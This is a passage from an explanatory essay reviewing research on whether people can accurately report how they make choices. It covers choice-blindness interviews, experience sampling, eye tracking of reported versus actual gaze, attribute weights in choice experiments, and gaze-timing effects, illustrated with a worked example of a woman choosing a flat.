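Students' accounts averaged 2,900 words in the interview, compared with 208 without it. Without the interview, students talked mostly about the women's features, whereas in the interview they described going back and forth between the photographs, laying one face over the other in their minds like tracing paper, or imagining how a woman would react if they said hello.

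Petitmengin and colleagues regard these accounts as reliable because the students who gave them could usually tell that the face was wrong, but a student can remember a face well and still be mistaken about how they came to prefer it. The researchers' own explanation weakens the inference further, since they attribute the higher detection rate to the repeated requests to recall the pictures, and the detailed accounts to the large number of questions. If they are right, students who spent half an hour picturing the face without discussing how they chose it should catch just as many swaps, but the experiment had no such group.

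One published interview shows how much of a person's account the swap does not test. A student called Rodolphe took two seconds to choose a face and then talked about it for more than 17 minutes. He described the contrast between black hair and white skin, and a frustration that he felt in his lungs for a quarter of a second. When the interviewer asked whether he had imagined the woman somewhere, he said yes and described a high bar stool, a tall photographer, a window and probably a small town. He then turned over the card and said it was not the one he had chosen.

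He was right, but he may have needed only to remember her hair and eyes, so this isn't evidence that he thought of a bar stool during those two seconds. The interviewer never mentioned a stool, but he may have imagined one only when asked whether he had pictured a setting. Rodolphe also said that he was exaggerating his feelings to make them understandable.

The students who failed to notice the swap pose a further difficulty. Petitmengin and colleagues discuss four of these students' accounts and find three particularly rich and consistent. They take consistency as a strong sign that an account is authentic, and suggest that these students missed the swap because they had chosen by feeling and kept no mental image of the face. That may be true, but if noticing a swap supports an account, failing to notice one should count at least a little against it. Smith and Miller had complained that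 no result could disprove Nisbett and Wilson's theory, and the same complaint could be made about this defence of the interview.

In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) argue that scientific measurements are reliable because they use coarse categories. Everyone can agree that a needle lies between two marks on a dial, even if they would describe its colour differently. Noticing a swap is a similarly coarse measure, because the person either says that the face is wrong or doesn't. The interview is supposed to produce much finer descriptions, and agreement about whether someone noticed the swap doesn't show that those descriptions are accurate.

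Petitmengin has since become more cautious about what the interview recovers. *The lived experience of remembering a 'good' interview* (2022), which she co-wrote, describes the result as a re-enactment in which people attend to things they had partly missed, rather than a full recovery of the original experience. A re-enactment may still be informative about the choice, but it may also contain things that were not in the original, and the person has no obvious way to tell which ones.

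### What else could have raised the detection rate

The two groups also heard different questions when they saw the card. Without the interview, the experimenter said "tell me why you chose it", which presupposes that the student did choose it. After the interview, the student turned over the card and said whether anything else came back to them. Students can much more easily answer the second question with "this is the wrong picture". This matters because people often notice a swap and say nothing, as the Tübingen experiments in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* showed.

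Half an hour of questions about one photograph may also make a person suspect that the photograph is special. Petitmengin and colleagues tried to offset this by telling the other students to look at their picture carefully. A hint to be alert may have little effect, since Vogel found that people kept missing false feedback even when told to look for it. But those people did not have a detailed memory of the original fresh in mind, and a hint might help more when someone has just spent half an hour recalling a face.

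The interviewer also knew which faces the experimenter had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using an interviewer who didn't know, but decided that a second person would change the conditions of the trick. They point out that anyone can check the recordings for hints about the faces, and add that an interviewer who wanted students to spot the swap could only help them by doing the interview well. But an expectant pause as the student reaches for the card would also help, and wouldn't appear in a transcript.

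People's attention during the choice may matter, as well as the questions they are asked afterwards. Lachaud, Jacquet and Baratgin (2022), in *Reducing Choice-Blindness?*, ran the face task online and found that experienced meditators were more likely to detect at least one swap than people who did not meditate. The researchers did not assign participants to meditate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, including how willing they were to say they had noticed a swap.

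### Froese's proposal and a replication that failed

Froese (2013), in *Interactively guided introspection is getting science closer to an effective consciousness meter*, welcomed the result. He thought the procedure needed some fine-tuning but that guided introspection might become the most reliable and exhaustive measure of consciousness available.

In 2011, Froese and two colleagues had already proposed a stricter test, which Olivares and colleagues describe. People glimpse a crowded display and can afterwards report only about four of its items, though they feel that they saw all of them. An interviewer who has not seen the display, and so can't give away the answers, then helps them recall more. Researchers can count how many of the additional items are correct, and could publish each interviewer's score alongside the reports they collected. As of 2015, Olivares and colleagues knew of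 no experiment that had carried out the proposal.

Both camps of interviewers had reservations. Petitmengin and a colleague objected to judging descriptions of experience by outside measures of performance, although her own face-swap experiment later relied on such a measure. A high score also wouldn't show that the interviewer was equally good at helping people describe a choice, where nobody can check the report against the display.

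In *First-person access to decision-making using micro-phenomenological self-inquiry*, Sparby, Lumma and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2013 experiment but replaced the interviewer with a written guide that untrained people used to question themselves. The result did not replicate, which the researchers suggest may be because the earlier experiment was flawed, the format was ineffective, or people need training before they can question themselves this way. They conclude that the written guide isn't sufficient.

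The failure doesn't refute the original finding, because written questions came without an interviewer to notice when someone slipped from describing into justifying. But it does narrow the claim, since the higher detection rate in 2013 didn't come simply from reading the right questions. It may have depended on the interviewer's skill, which would support the method, or only on the interviewer's presence and expectations. An experiment with a trained interviewer who doesn't know about the swaps could separate these possibilities.

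### Eyewitness interviews and random beeps

The cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s for questioning eyewitnesses, also starts by returning people to the scene. Witnesses picture where they were and how they felt, report everything they can, however trivial, and sometimes go through the events in a different order. In experiments, people watch a film or a staged incident so that researchers can check each detail they report. Researchers have generally found that the method brings out more correct details than a standard interview does, with a smaller increase in wrong ones. This supports the second step of Hanna's interview, at least for things she saw and heard, but researchers have no record against which to check her account of what she was thinking.

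Another way to get around a weak memory is to ask sooner. In descriptive experience sampling, developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, participants carry a device that beeps at random five or six times a day. At each beep they note what was in their experience at that moment, and about a day later an interviewer goes through the notes with them. Repeating this over several days gives them practice. In one sample discussed in Hurlburt (2011), the television was on in the living room, but the participant, Nathan, was neither seeing nor hearing it, so an observer in the room might well have guessed wrong about what he was experiencing.

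Bass-Krueger, Wiedemann and Demšar (2024) point out in *Comparing Two Methods for Exploring Consciousness* that Hurlburt's method meets the conditions Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested for testing whether people can be aware of a process. The method is less suited to studying choices, because with six beeps a day, one will rarely sound just as a person makes up their mind. Petitmengin also considers the beeper unsuitable for very brief events. A researcher could sound the beeper while people compare listings, though the interruption might change what they choose.

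Bass-Krueger and colleagues used both beeper sampling and interviews with four people doing the same mental imagery task. The beeper sampling brought out finer visual detail, while the interviews brought out more about how the experience developed and how people approached the task. With so few participants and no independent record of their experience, the comparison can't show which method was more accurate, but it suggests that the kind of account people give depends partly on the method.

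The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that asking sooner solves the problem. In *Perplexities of Consciousness*, he argues that people are often wrong or ignorant about their experience even while they are having it. For instance, they can't say whether joy is always something they feel, or whether it is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut. If he is right, Rodolphe could have been mistaken about the frustration in his lungs even if someone had asked him during the two seconds. Schwitzgebel's argument casts much less doubt on a report like "I was thinking about the traffic", which doesn't require Hanna to say what the thought felt like.

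### Checking the account against a recording

Some statements in these interviews can be checked directly. Petitmengin and colleagues noted that recording students' eye movements could have shown whether they were right about which face they had looked at first, but no recording was made. Researchers have since begun to combine interviews with data collected during the experience. In *Micro-phenomenology of immersion and perceived presences under DMT*, a study of a psychedelic drug, the interviewers went over ratings that participants had given during the experience to help them remember the order of events. In 2025, a speaker at LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, presented pilot studies of people solving mathematical problems and following proofs, with examples of how to match their descriptions to recordings of their gaze.

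The ratings in the drug study helped people remember, so they can't independently check the same memories. A gaze recording can, if the person gives their account before seeing it. Rodolphe said that he scanned the first face from the hair down to the jaw, then the second in the same way, and then returned to the first. An eye tracker could have checked each of those steps, but not what he said about the bar stool.

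## Eye tracking compared with what people say they looked at

A researcher could have checked Rodolphe's account with an eye tracker, which films the eyes and calculates many times a second where on a screen they are pointing. Software then divides the recording into pauses, called fixations, and the fast jumps between them. A fixation usually lasts between a fifth and half a second, and a jump only a few hundredths of a second. To study how Hanna reads a listing, a researcher would draw a box around each item, such as the rent or the floor plan, and count the fixations inside it.

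The number of fixations counted depends on the researcher's decisions. In *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*, Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues counted a fixation only if the gaze stayed in one small area for at least 80 milliseconds. They also discarded the first fixation on every screen, because the eyes were already resting there when the picture appeared. A finding that someone never looked at the rent therefore means that no fixation of the required length fell inside the area defined for it.

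Researchers treat gaze as a sign of attention because the eye sees fine detail only in the central part of the visual field, roughly 2% of the whole. Someone choosing a flat has to look at the rent to read it, and their attention will normally go there too. But people can also attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. For example, a driver watching the road may notice a cyclist at the edge of their vision.

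People can also look at something without taking it in. *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn associated with change* describes "attentive blank stares", in which people look at an object before and after it changes but still miss the change. In *Eye Movements, Visual Search and Scene Memory, in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, people searched a virtual home for one object after another. Glancing at an object while looking for something else did not help them find it later, and some objects were hard to find even after 10 or 20 such glances.

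### Where people think they looked

The most favourable evidence about people's knowledge of their own gaze comes from *Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search* (Marti, Bayet and Dehaene, 2015). The study tested a prediction of global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of whatever information is in a central mental store. Like Ericsson and Simon's model, the theory implies that people can report each step of a task that passes through short-term memory. Eleven people searched for a red T among red and green letters. After each search, the letters reappeared and the participants clicked everywhere they thought their eyes had rested.

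When people clicked on the places they thought they had looked, 55% of their actual fixations matched a nearby click. Only 22% matched when the clicks were compared with fixations from a different, randomly chosen search. However, the researchers had secretly shown each display twice, and the clicks from one viewing matched 53% of the fixations from the other. Most of the agreement could therefore come from people knowing where they would tend to look in such a display, without remembering where they had looked.

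The order of the clicks is better evidence of memory. In searches where people correctly reported between three and seven fixations, the order they gave correlated at 0.63 with the true order, compared with 0.11 for the other viewing of the same display. These searches were only about a third of the total, so the result describes people's more successful reports.

Participants missed 42% of their fixations in searches with three or fewer fixations, and 55% in searches with seven or more. The limited capacity of short-term memory can explain the increase, but not why people missed so many in the shortest searches.

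People also clicked on places where their eyes had not rested, and these false clicks made up 31% of the total. Marti and colleagues suggest that some of them show where people had moved their attention to another letter without moving their eyes. Each false click went with about 137 milliseconds of extra search time, and the real fixations next to it in the sequence were longer than usual, at 206 milliseconds against 182. Both results fit that explanation, so people may have partly reported their attention when asked about their eyes.

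*Introspection during visual search* (2014) also concluded that people can monitor their own mental processes in simple tasks, after controlling for what they could learn by observing their own behaviour.

Clarke, Mahon and colleagues found much less self-knowledge in *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*. They point out that Marti's participants knew they would have to report their fixations, and may have searched in a way that was easy to remember. Marti and colleagues had found only small differences between these searches and others that required no report, but Clarke and colleagues think even a small change of strategy could improve the reports.

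In the first of three experiments, people searched 28 crowded cartoons from the *Where's Wally?* books without knowing they would be asked about their gaze. They then saw each cartoon again with two lines drawn over it, one tracing their own gaze and the other someone else's. When both people had been looking for the same thing, participants could not tell which line was theirs. When the other person had been looking for something else, participants chose correctly between 64% and 77% of the time, depending on the instructions.

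This suggests that participants remembered what they had been looking for and chose the line that fitted it. Similarly, participants in *Interpreting Dynamic and Static Gaze Displays* (van Wermeskerken, Litchfield and van Gog, 2017) could recognise from a gaze display which instruction the viewer had been following, whether the gaze was their own or someone else's.

In the second experiment by Clarke and colleagues, people viewed a photograph for three seconds, named about five objects they remembered, and sometimes had to say whether they had looked directly at a particular object. Their answers depended more on whether they had named the object than on whether they had looked at it. They said yes for an estimated 14% of objects they had neither looked at nor named, 33% of those they had looked at but not named, and 63% of those they had named but not looked at.

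Inferring from memory in this way is sensible because people tend to remember the objects they look at, but it added little to the participants' accuracy. A person who claimed to have looked at every object in question would have scored better than many of them.

The third experiment made the task as easy as possible. People moved their eyes to a single cross, knowing that they would then see a replay of either their own eye movement or someone else's. They correctly judged whose it was 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Only 5 of the 28 participants did better than chance, and the best of them scored 70%.

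In *You think you know where you looked?*, Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016) had people search scenes or look for changes in them, and on a quarter of trials asked them to recall where they had looked. According to Mahon, Clarke and Hunt's (2018) summary in *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, people were no better at remembering where they had just looked than at guessing where other people would look.

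Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017), in *Even if I showed you where you looked*, tested whether showing people their own gaze helps them remember where they looked. Their 17 participants searched *Where's Waldo?* pictures for three seconds, then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. The researchers drew circles around the clicks and the real fixations and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was 26%, compared with 21% expected by chance and a best achievable score of 66%. In half of the trials, a bright spotlight followed the person's gaze during the search while the rest of the picture was dim, but this raised the overlap only to 28%.

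Chua and Kosovicheva (2024), in *Follow the Dot*, raised the possibility that people have some knowledge of their gaze that they can't put into words or clicks. *Awareness of gaze behaviour is limited* reports a test in which participants followed a moving dot with their eyes. They were not significantly faster or more accurate when the dot replayed their own earlier eye movements than when it replayed another person's. They followed their own movements more accurately when these ran forwards than when they ran backwards, but anyone's eye movements may be harder to follow in reverse.

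### Attention that people do not notice

Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know the focus of their attention at any given moment. Poor reports of gaze don't contradict this by themselves, because people can attend to something they aren't looking at. The experiments by Mahon and colleagues are stronger evidence against it.

Participants had to look straight at an orange circle in a ring of red ones. In half of the trials, an extra red circle suddenly appeared, and it often drew their eyes. In the first experiment, people said after each trial whether their eyes had gone directly to the target. When they reported a mistake, they were right about 90% of the time, but the typical participant reported only 40% of their mistakes. Two of the researchers also took part, and their results looked similar.

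The second experiment measured attention separately from gaze. People had to say which way a letter C inside the orange circle was facing, and the extra circle also contained a C. If the extra circle had attracted a person's attention, its letter should have affected how quickly they answered. The effect was similar whether or not people realised they had looked at the wrong circle, so attention, as well as gaze, can go somewhere without the person being aware of it. People were more likely to notice the mistake if their eyes had stayed on the extra circle for longer.

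"Attention" here means a process that favours one place on a screen over another for a fraction of a second. Nisbett and Wilson were probably thinking of something slower, such as what a person is occupied with. Someone who says "I was looking for the red T" is reporting an aim that lasted for the whole task, and none of these experiments suggests that people are bad at reporting such aims. Hanna could know that she was comparing rents and still be unable to say whether she looked at the larger flat's rent twice or five times.

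### Attributes that people say they ignored

In a choice experiment, economists show people a series of invented products that differ in several attributes, then fit attribute weights to the choices to estimate what each attribute is worth. The usual models assume that people considered everything on the screen, so many studies ask participants afterwards which attributes they ignored, then set the weights of those attributes to zero.

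These answers are hard to interpret. Van Loo and colleagues note that people may forget how they chose, understand the question differently or give the answer that sounds best. A single question at the end also can't capture cases where someone ignored the price in three choices and considered it in five. Asking after every choice avoids this problem, but it reveals what the researcher is interested in and may change where people look next. Several earlier studies found that attributes people said they had ignored had still influenced their choices.

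*Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments* (Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley, 2013) gives an example of how people's reports of what they ignored can mislead. A shopper who says they ignored the salt in their food may mean that they knew it was bad for them and chose the salty product anyway. In that case, they took in the information and may even have given it some weight.

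To separate these possibilities, Balcombe and colleagues distinguish four ways of neglecting an attribute. A person may not process all the information about it, not let it influence their choices, say they ignored it, or not look at it. The researchers recorded where people looked as they chose between foods with British "traffic light" labels, which show nutrient levels in red, amber and green. This let them compare what people said they had ignored with what they had not looked at, and use the choices to find out how much each kind of neglect mattered.

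Their model reduces the weight of a neglected attribute without assuming that it falls to zero:

weight used = ordinary weight × τ(said) × τ(gaze)

Each τ lies between 0 and 1, and applies only if the person neglected the attribute in that way. A τ(said) of 0 would mean that attributes people claimed to ignore had no influence on their choices, and a value of 1 that the claim was unrelated to the attribute's weight. The choices determine the best value for each τ.

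Suppose the kitchen normally has a weight of 0.20 for flat-hunters, and the model multiplies that weight by 0.5 if someone says they ignored the kitchen and by 0.6 if they hardly looked at it. The weight would then be 0.10 for someone who looked at the kitchen but says they ignored it, 0.12 for someone who hardly looked at it but says they considered it, and 0.06 for someone who hardly looked at it and says they ignored it.

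Balcombe and colleagues found that people's reports differed substantially from what they looked at. Only a minority consistently failed to look at an attribute, and most people looked at most attributes most of the time. Yet the reports and the gaze recordings each gave information about people's preferences that the other did not. Someone who says they ignored an attribute they looked at may be right, since "ignored" can mean that they read it but gave it little weight.

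The study also found no compelling evidence that people looked more at the attributes they valued more. So counting Hanna's fixations on the rent would be a poor way to find out how much it matters to her, as would counting how often she mentions it.

Van Loo and colleagues tested the opposite assumption, that an attribute people don't look at can't affect their choice. They showed 81 coffee buyers eight pairs of packages and asked them to choose one or neither from each pair. The packages differed in price and in four sustainability labels, such as Fair Trade and USDA Organic. Because one glance may not be enough to take something in, the researchers tried both one and two fixations as the minimum for counting an attribute as looked at. They also compared classifying buyers separately for each choice with classifying them once for the whole series.

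Some of the labels that people had not looked at had no detectable influence on their choices. But price influenced choices even where the eye-tracking recordings indicated that people had ignored it, and this held under every definition of ignoring that the researchers tried.

Some of these buyers may have seen the price out of the corner of their eye, or in a glance too short for the software to count. The tracker also failed to record people's eyes about a tenth of the time. Someone who looked at the price in three of the eight choices would count as ignoring it under the definition that covered the whole series, but this can't explain why the result was the same when the researchers classified each choice separately. Van Loo and colleagues conclude that eye tracking does not always identify neglected attributes correctly, and that how well it works may depend on the attribute.

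When a report and a recording disagree, the recording isn't automatically right. Krucien, Ryan and Hermens accept this in *Visual attention in multi-attributes choices*. They treat how people process information as not directly observable, and estimate it from the choices and the gaze recordings together.

### A model in which looking changes the choice

Gaze can serve as a record of what people took in, but it may also affect which option they prefer. The best-known account of how this could happen is the attentional drift diffusion model, which Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel introduced in 2010 in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*.

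In the model, a person choosing between two options builds up evidence for one against the other, moment by moment and with a good deal of random noise. When the evidence reaches a fixed threshold on either side, they choose that option. While they look at one option, they discount the value of the other by a factor θ:

- Looking at the first option, the evidence changes on average by V₁ − θV₂.
- Looking at the second option, it changes on average by θV₁ − V₂.

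Positive numbers favour the first option and negative numbers the second. A scaling constant, which sets how fast the evidence builds up, multiplies both expressions. If θ is 1, it makes no difference where the person looks. If θ is 0, the value of the option they aren't looking at has no effect at that moment. Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to hungry students' choices between pairs of snacks they had rated beforehand, and the best-fitting value of θ was about 0.3.

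Suppose Hanna values one flat at 5 and another at 4, and compares their photographs. With θ at 0.3, the net evidence is 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 while she looks at the first flat, and 0.3 × 5 − 4 = −2.5 while she looks at the second. If she divides her time equally, the average is 0.65 in favour of the first flat. Without the discount it would be 1, so the discount makes noise more likely to lead her to choose the second flat.

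The average evidence is 3.8g − 2.5(1 − g), where g is the share of her time she spends looking at the better flat. This is zero when g is 2.5 ÷ 6.3, or about 40%. So if she looks at the worse flat for more than about 60% of the time, the evidence will on average lead her to choose it, although she values it less.

The gap between 3.8 and −2.5 is 6.3, which is 0.7 times the sum of the two flats' values. For flats worth 9 and 8, the gap would be 11.9, so the model predicts that gaze matters more when both options are attractive. When both options have negative values, the model predicts that looking at one makes people less likely to choose it.

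If the model is right, how long Hanna looked at each photograph influenced her choice, but she would almost certainly leave this out of her explanation. To include it, she would have to know how long she had looked, which people report poorly, and consider that a plausible reason for renting a flat. Her remark about the quiet could still correctly explain why she valued the flat at all.

### Whether looking causes the choice

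People usually look longer at what they go on to choose, but this doesn't show that looking made them choose it. Someone who already prefers one flat may look at it more because they like it or are checking it for faults before they commit. In the model, where people look doesn't depend on the values of the options, so if people look more at what they already prefer, the fitted θ may exaggerate the effect of looking.

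Researchers can test whether looking affects choice by controlling how long people look. In 2003, Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues alternated two faces on a screen, showing one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. After enough repetitions, people chose the face they had seen for longer about 59% of the time. In 2008, Armel, Rangel and a colleague used a similar method with foods and posters. People were 6 to 11% more likely to choose an attractive item if they saw it for longer, but 7% less likely to choose an unpleasant food. Mere familiarity would have made people more likely to choose the unpleasant foods too, so the reversal supports the model.

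These experiments show that looking can influence a choice, though the effect is modest and the options were mostly close in value. Longer viewing also gives people more time to find something they like about an option, which would be an ordinary reason for choosing it. The results are also compatible with an emerging preference influencing where people look, since in everyday choices they decide that for themselves.

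### Moral choices timed by gaze

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (2015), Philip Pärnamets and colleagues tested whether they could influence people's moral choices by using their gaze to time the decision. Participants considered questions such as whether murder is ever justifiable, with two possible answers on the screen. The computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250 milliseconds, the computer prompted them to choose immediately.

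Participants chose the target about 58% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the timing appears to have changed at least 8 choices in every 100. Participants did not realise that the computer was using their gaze to time the question.

Because the computer picked the target at random, the result is evidence that the timing of the interruption affected people's answers. It is weaker evidence that looking affected them, because the computer didn't control where people looked and only waited for a suitable moment to interrupt. A participant might waver between the two answers and look at whichever one they currently favour. Interrupting them while they looked at the target would then mean interrupting them while they favoured it, so they would choose it more often even if gaze had no influence on their opinion.

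Ben Newell had defended the stocking shoppers' reports with Shanks. In *Perceptual but not complex moral judgments can be biased by exploiting the dynamics of eye-gaze* (2018), he and Mike Le Pelley disputed the effect itself. They first used gaze to time people's answers in a visual task, and the timing had a small but detectable effect when the pictures contained no information that could settle the answer. They found no such effect in a second experiment with moral questions.

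One failed replication can't rule out a small influence, but it makes the 58% figure an unreliable basis for general claims about moral choice. The difference in results between the two tasks is also plausible, because someone with no basis for choosing may be easily swayed, whereas someone asked about murder probably already has an opinion.

Even a reliable effect would apply only to answers printed on a screen. Most of what people attend to in a moral choice has no location that an eye tracker could record. If Hanna were deciding whether to move away from her ill father, she might think about what he would say, what her sister would have to take on, or a promise she had made years ago, while staring at the same page of listings. Many attentional policies, the criteria that a values card lists, also have no location on a screen. A researcher could display the considerations and record which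 ones Hanna read, but would then have supplied the thoughts she was supposed to report.

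## Reported and measured weights in choices of homes and films

Psychologists first compared reported attribute weights with fitted ones in studies of experts. In 1968, for example, Slovic asked two young brokers, each with about three years' experience, to judge stocks on 11 factors.

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such research in 1971 in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, a survey of several hundred recent studies of judgement. According to Nisbett and Wilson, most of the studies that concerned self-knowledge involved clinical psychologists, who diagnosed patients from scores on a personality test, or stockbrokers, who assessed stocks from figures such as growth potential. The experts then said how heavily they had relied on each score or figure, and the researchers compared these answers with weights calculated from the judgements.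 Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that the studies "all found serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights". Nisbett and Wilson thought this conclusion was fair, but were more struck that nearly all the studies had found some agreement.

When reported and measured weights differ, the measurement may be wrong rather than the expert. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two reconstructions of how someone decides, one by a statistician and one by the person, and that either can be wrong. Rakow once applied the usual analysis to a statistical formula that used seven facts about university applicants to predict whether they would get a place. The analysis detected only five. A person who had used all seven and said so would have appeared to lack self-knowledge.

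Errors also arise when a statistician fits the standard model of weighted scores to someone who takes a shortcut. Suppose Hanna always takes the larger of two flats, whether the difference is two square metres or forty. Under the standard model, two square metres should count for little against a big difference in rent. When she takes the larger flat anyway, the statistician has to treat her choice as a mistake or attribute it to some other feature of the flat. Hanna could correctly say "I just went for the bigger one", but her answer would not match the fitted weights. A similar problem arises with stock analysts, many of whom told researchers that a recent price change means nothing until they know how many shares changed hands. If that is how they judge stocks, no single weight for the price change can describe its effect on their choices.

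Another approach is to teach people a set of weights, so that nobody has to estimate them. In the first of two experiments, John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, had nine students guess the prices of 100 diamonds from ratings of their cut, colour, clarity and carat. After each guess, a computer showed the "true" price, which it calculated with this formula and a small random error:

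price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500

Afterwards the students ranked the four features and said how many times more important one was than another. Across both experiments, which had 17 participants in all, prices calculated from the stated weights closely matched prices calculated from the true weights. John and Edwards wrote that recent research had not confirmed the pessimism of 1971, and took their results as strong evidence that people are aware of their cognitive processes.

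But the students could have learned what makes a diamond expensive without knowing how they had been pricing diamonds. Three of the nine students gave weights that did not fit their guesses for the last 50 diamonds. A close match with the true prices was also fairly easy to achieve, since guesses based on carat alone would have correlated with them at 0.84. The students' actual guesses had a median correlation of only 0.76 in the second half of the session.

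### A hundred choices between two options

Morris and colleagues published a more thorough comparison in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed someone else's. Separately, 147 decision scientists predicted the results. The participants were Americans recruited online to match the national population in age, race and gender.

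Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes of each. In the first two studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Everyone in the first study saw the same pairs of homes, but each person in the second got a new set, in case the results depended on the particular pairs. In the third study, people chose between real films on attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. At the end they had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen, so their choices had a small consequence.

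Participants had to wait seven seconds before making each choice. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

To avoid assuming one rule for everybody, Morris and colleagues allowed for three common shortcuts:

- **Single attribute:** the person decides on one attribute and ignores the rest.
- **Equal weights:** the person considers several attributes but counts them all equally.
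- **Better or worse:** the person registers which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much. If homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, one of 2,000 would normally score 0.5 for size and one of 1,600 would score 0.3. With this shortcut, they score 1 and 0.

People can use the "better or worse" shortcut alone or with either of the others, so there are six possible methods, including the full calculation with no shortcuts. From each person's 100 choices, the researchers estimated how probable each method was and which weights fitted best under it. They then averaged the weights across methods, counting the more probable methods more heavily. Tested on simulated choosers whose methods and weights were known, this procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts in more than 80% of cases. Only 40% of the real participants used the full calculation,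 though earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did.

After the last choice, participants described in their own words how they had chosen, but the published analysis uses their answers to structured questions instead. Participants read an explanation of each shortcut and rated how well it described what they had done. To report their weights, they rated each attribute on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices", ticked the attributes they had cared about, and picked the one they had used most.

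### How well the reports matched the choices

For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The correlation is high if the attributes the person said mattered most also counted most in their choices. The researchers also calculated the average gap between reported and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | Homes, same pairs for all | Homes, different pairs | Films |
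|---|---|---|---|
| Number of choosers | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Mean correlation without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Mean correlation for each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Mean gap between reported and fitted weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Reported all shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. People who relied on one attribute could get a correlation of 1 by naming it, and most did. Excluding these people lowers the averages only slightly. Someone could also score well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, without knowing how they had weighed the others. The results for the three most heavily weighted attributes make this explanation unlikely for homes, but for films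 the correlation falls to 0.42.

People knew less about their method than about their weights. Between 35 and 47% identified their method correctly, well above the 17% expected from random guessing among six methods. But 17% is a little low as an estimate of chance, because 40% of participants used the full calculation. If a random 40% had also said they used it, 16% of people would have been right about that method alone, before counting any matches on the other five. Better evidence of self-knowledge is that people who used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who didn't use it. Still, most participants got at least one shortcut wrong, and errors in the model fitting probably explain only some of these cases.

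### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose Hanna makes 100 such choices between flats that differ in only four attributes, with these results:

| | Quiet | Low rent | Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reported weight | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The mean gap is 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1. To get the correlation, we first subtract the average of each row of weights, 0.325 for the fitted weights and 0.375 for the reported ones. Multiplying the remainders for each attribute and adding up the products gives 0.3325. The squared remainders add up to 0.3875 for the fitted weights and 0.3275 for the reported ones, so the correlation is:

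r = 0.3325 ÷ √(0.3875 × 0.3275) ≈ 0.93

The correlation does not depend on the overall size of the numbers. If Hanna had reported exactly half of each fitted weight (0.4, 0.2, 0.05 and 0), the correlation would be 1, but the mean gap would rise to 0.16. She would have correctly described the relative importance of the four attributes but used a smaller part of the scale.

Both measures can also look good when a person is wrong about what mattered most. If Hanna had reported 0.55 for quiet and 0.6 for low rent, and been exactly right about the other two attributes, she would have put the top two in the wrong order. Her correlation would still be 0.86 and her mean gap 0.11, close to the averages for the second study of homes.

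Even Hanna's first report, with its correlation of 0.93, would sometimes predict the wrong choice. Suppose two flats differ only in that one scores 0.3 for quiet and 0.9 for low rent, while the other scores 0.7 and 0.3. With the fitted weights, the first flat is worth 0.60 and the second 0.68, which predicts that she will take the quieter one. With the weights she reported, they are worth 0.75 and 0.67, which predicts that she will take the cheaper one.

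Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, ran four experiments on choosing a school. Participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools that differed in seven attributes, such as the graduation rate. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. In 16 to 21% of the choices, the reported weights and the weights fitted to participants' choices favored different schools. Parents of teenagers knew their own weights no better than a mixed group of parents and other adults did.

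The average correlations in these experiments ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, well below those for homes. But the two teams calculated different correlations. Morris and colleagues tested, for each person, whether the attributes that person claimed to give more weight did get more weight. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who claimed to give it more weight than others did so. If almost everyone cares more about a school's graduation rate than about how other parents rate it, saying so raises the correlation under the first method but not the second. The high correlations for homes could therefore be partly due to knowledge of what people in general want from a home.

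Cash and Oppenheimer may also have underestimated people's self-knowledge, because they had only 14 choices per person and assumed that everyone used the full calculation. They allowed for some measurement error by simulating people with perfect self-knowledge, whose correlations averaged between 0.77 and 0.79 in the first three experiments. But the simulated people always chose the school with the highest total. A real person who took shortcuts or sometimes changed their mind could have a lower correlation and still describe their choices accurately.

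### People who watched the same choices

Morris and colleagues also compared choosers with observers, pairing each observer with a chooser from the first study of homes or the study of films. The observer saw the same 100 tables and waited the same seven seconds, then learned which option the chooser had taken and had to click on it. At the end, the observer answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Observers, but not choosers, earned a bonus for accuracy.

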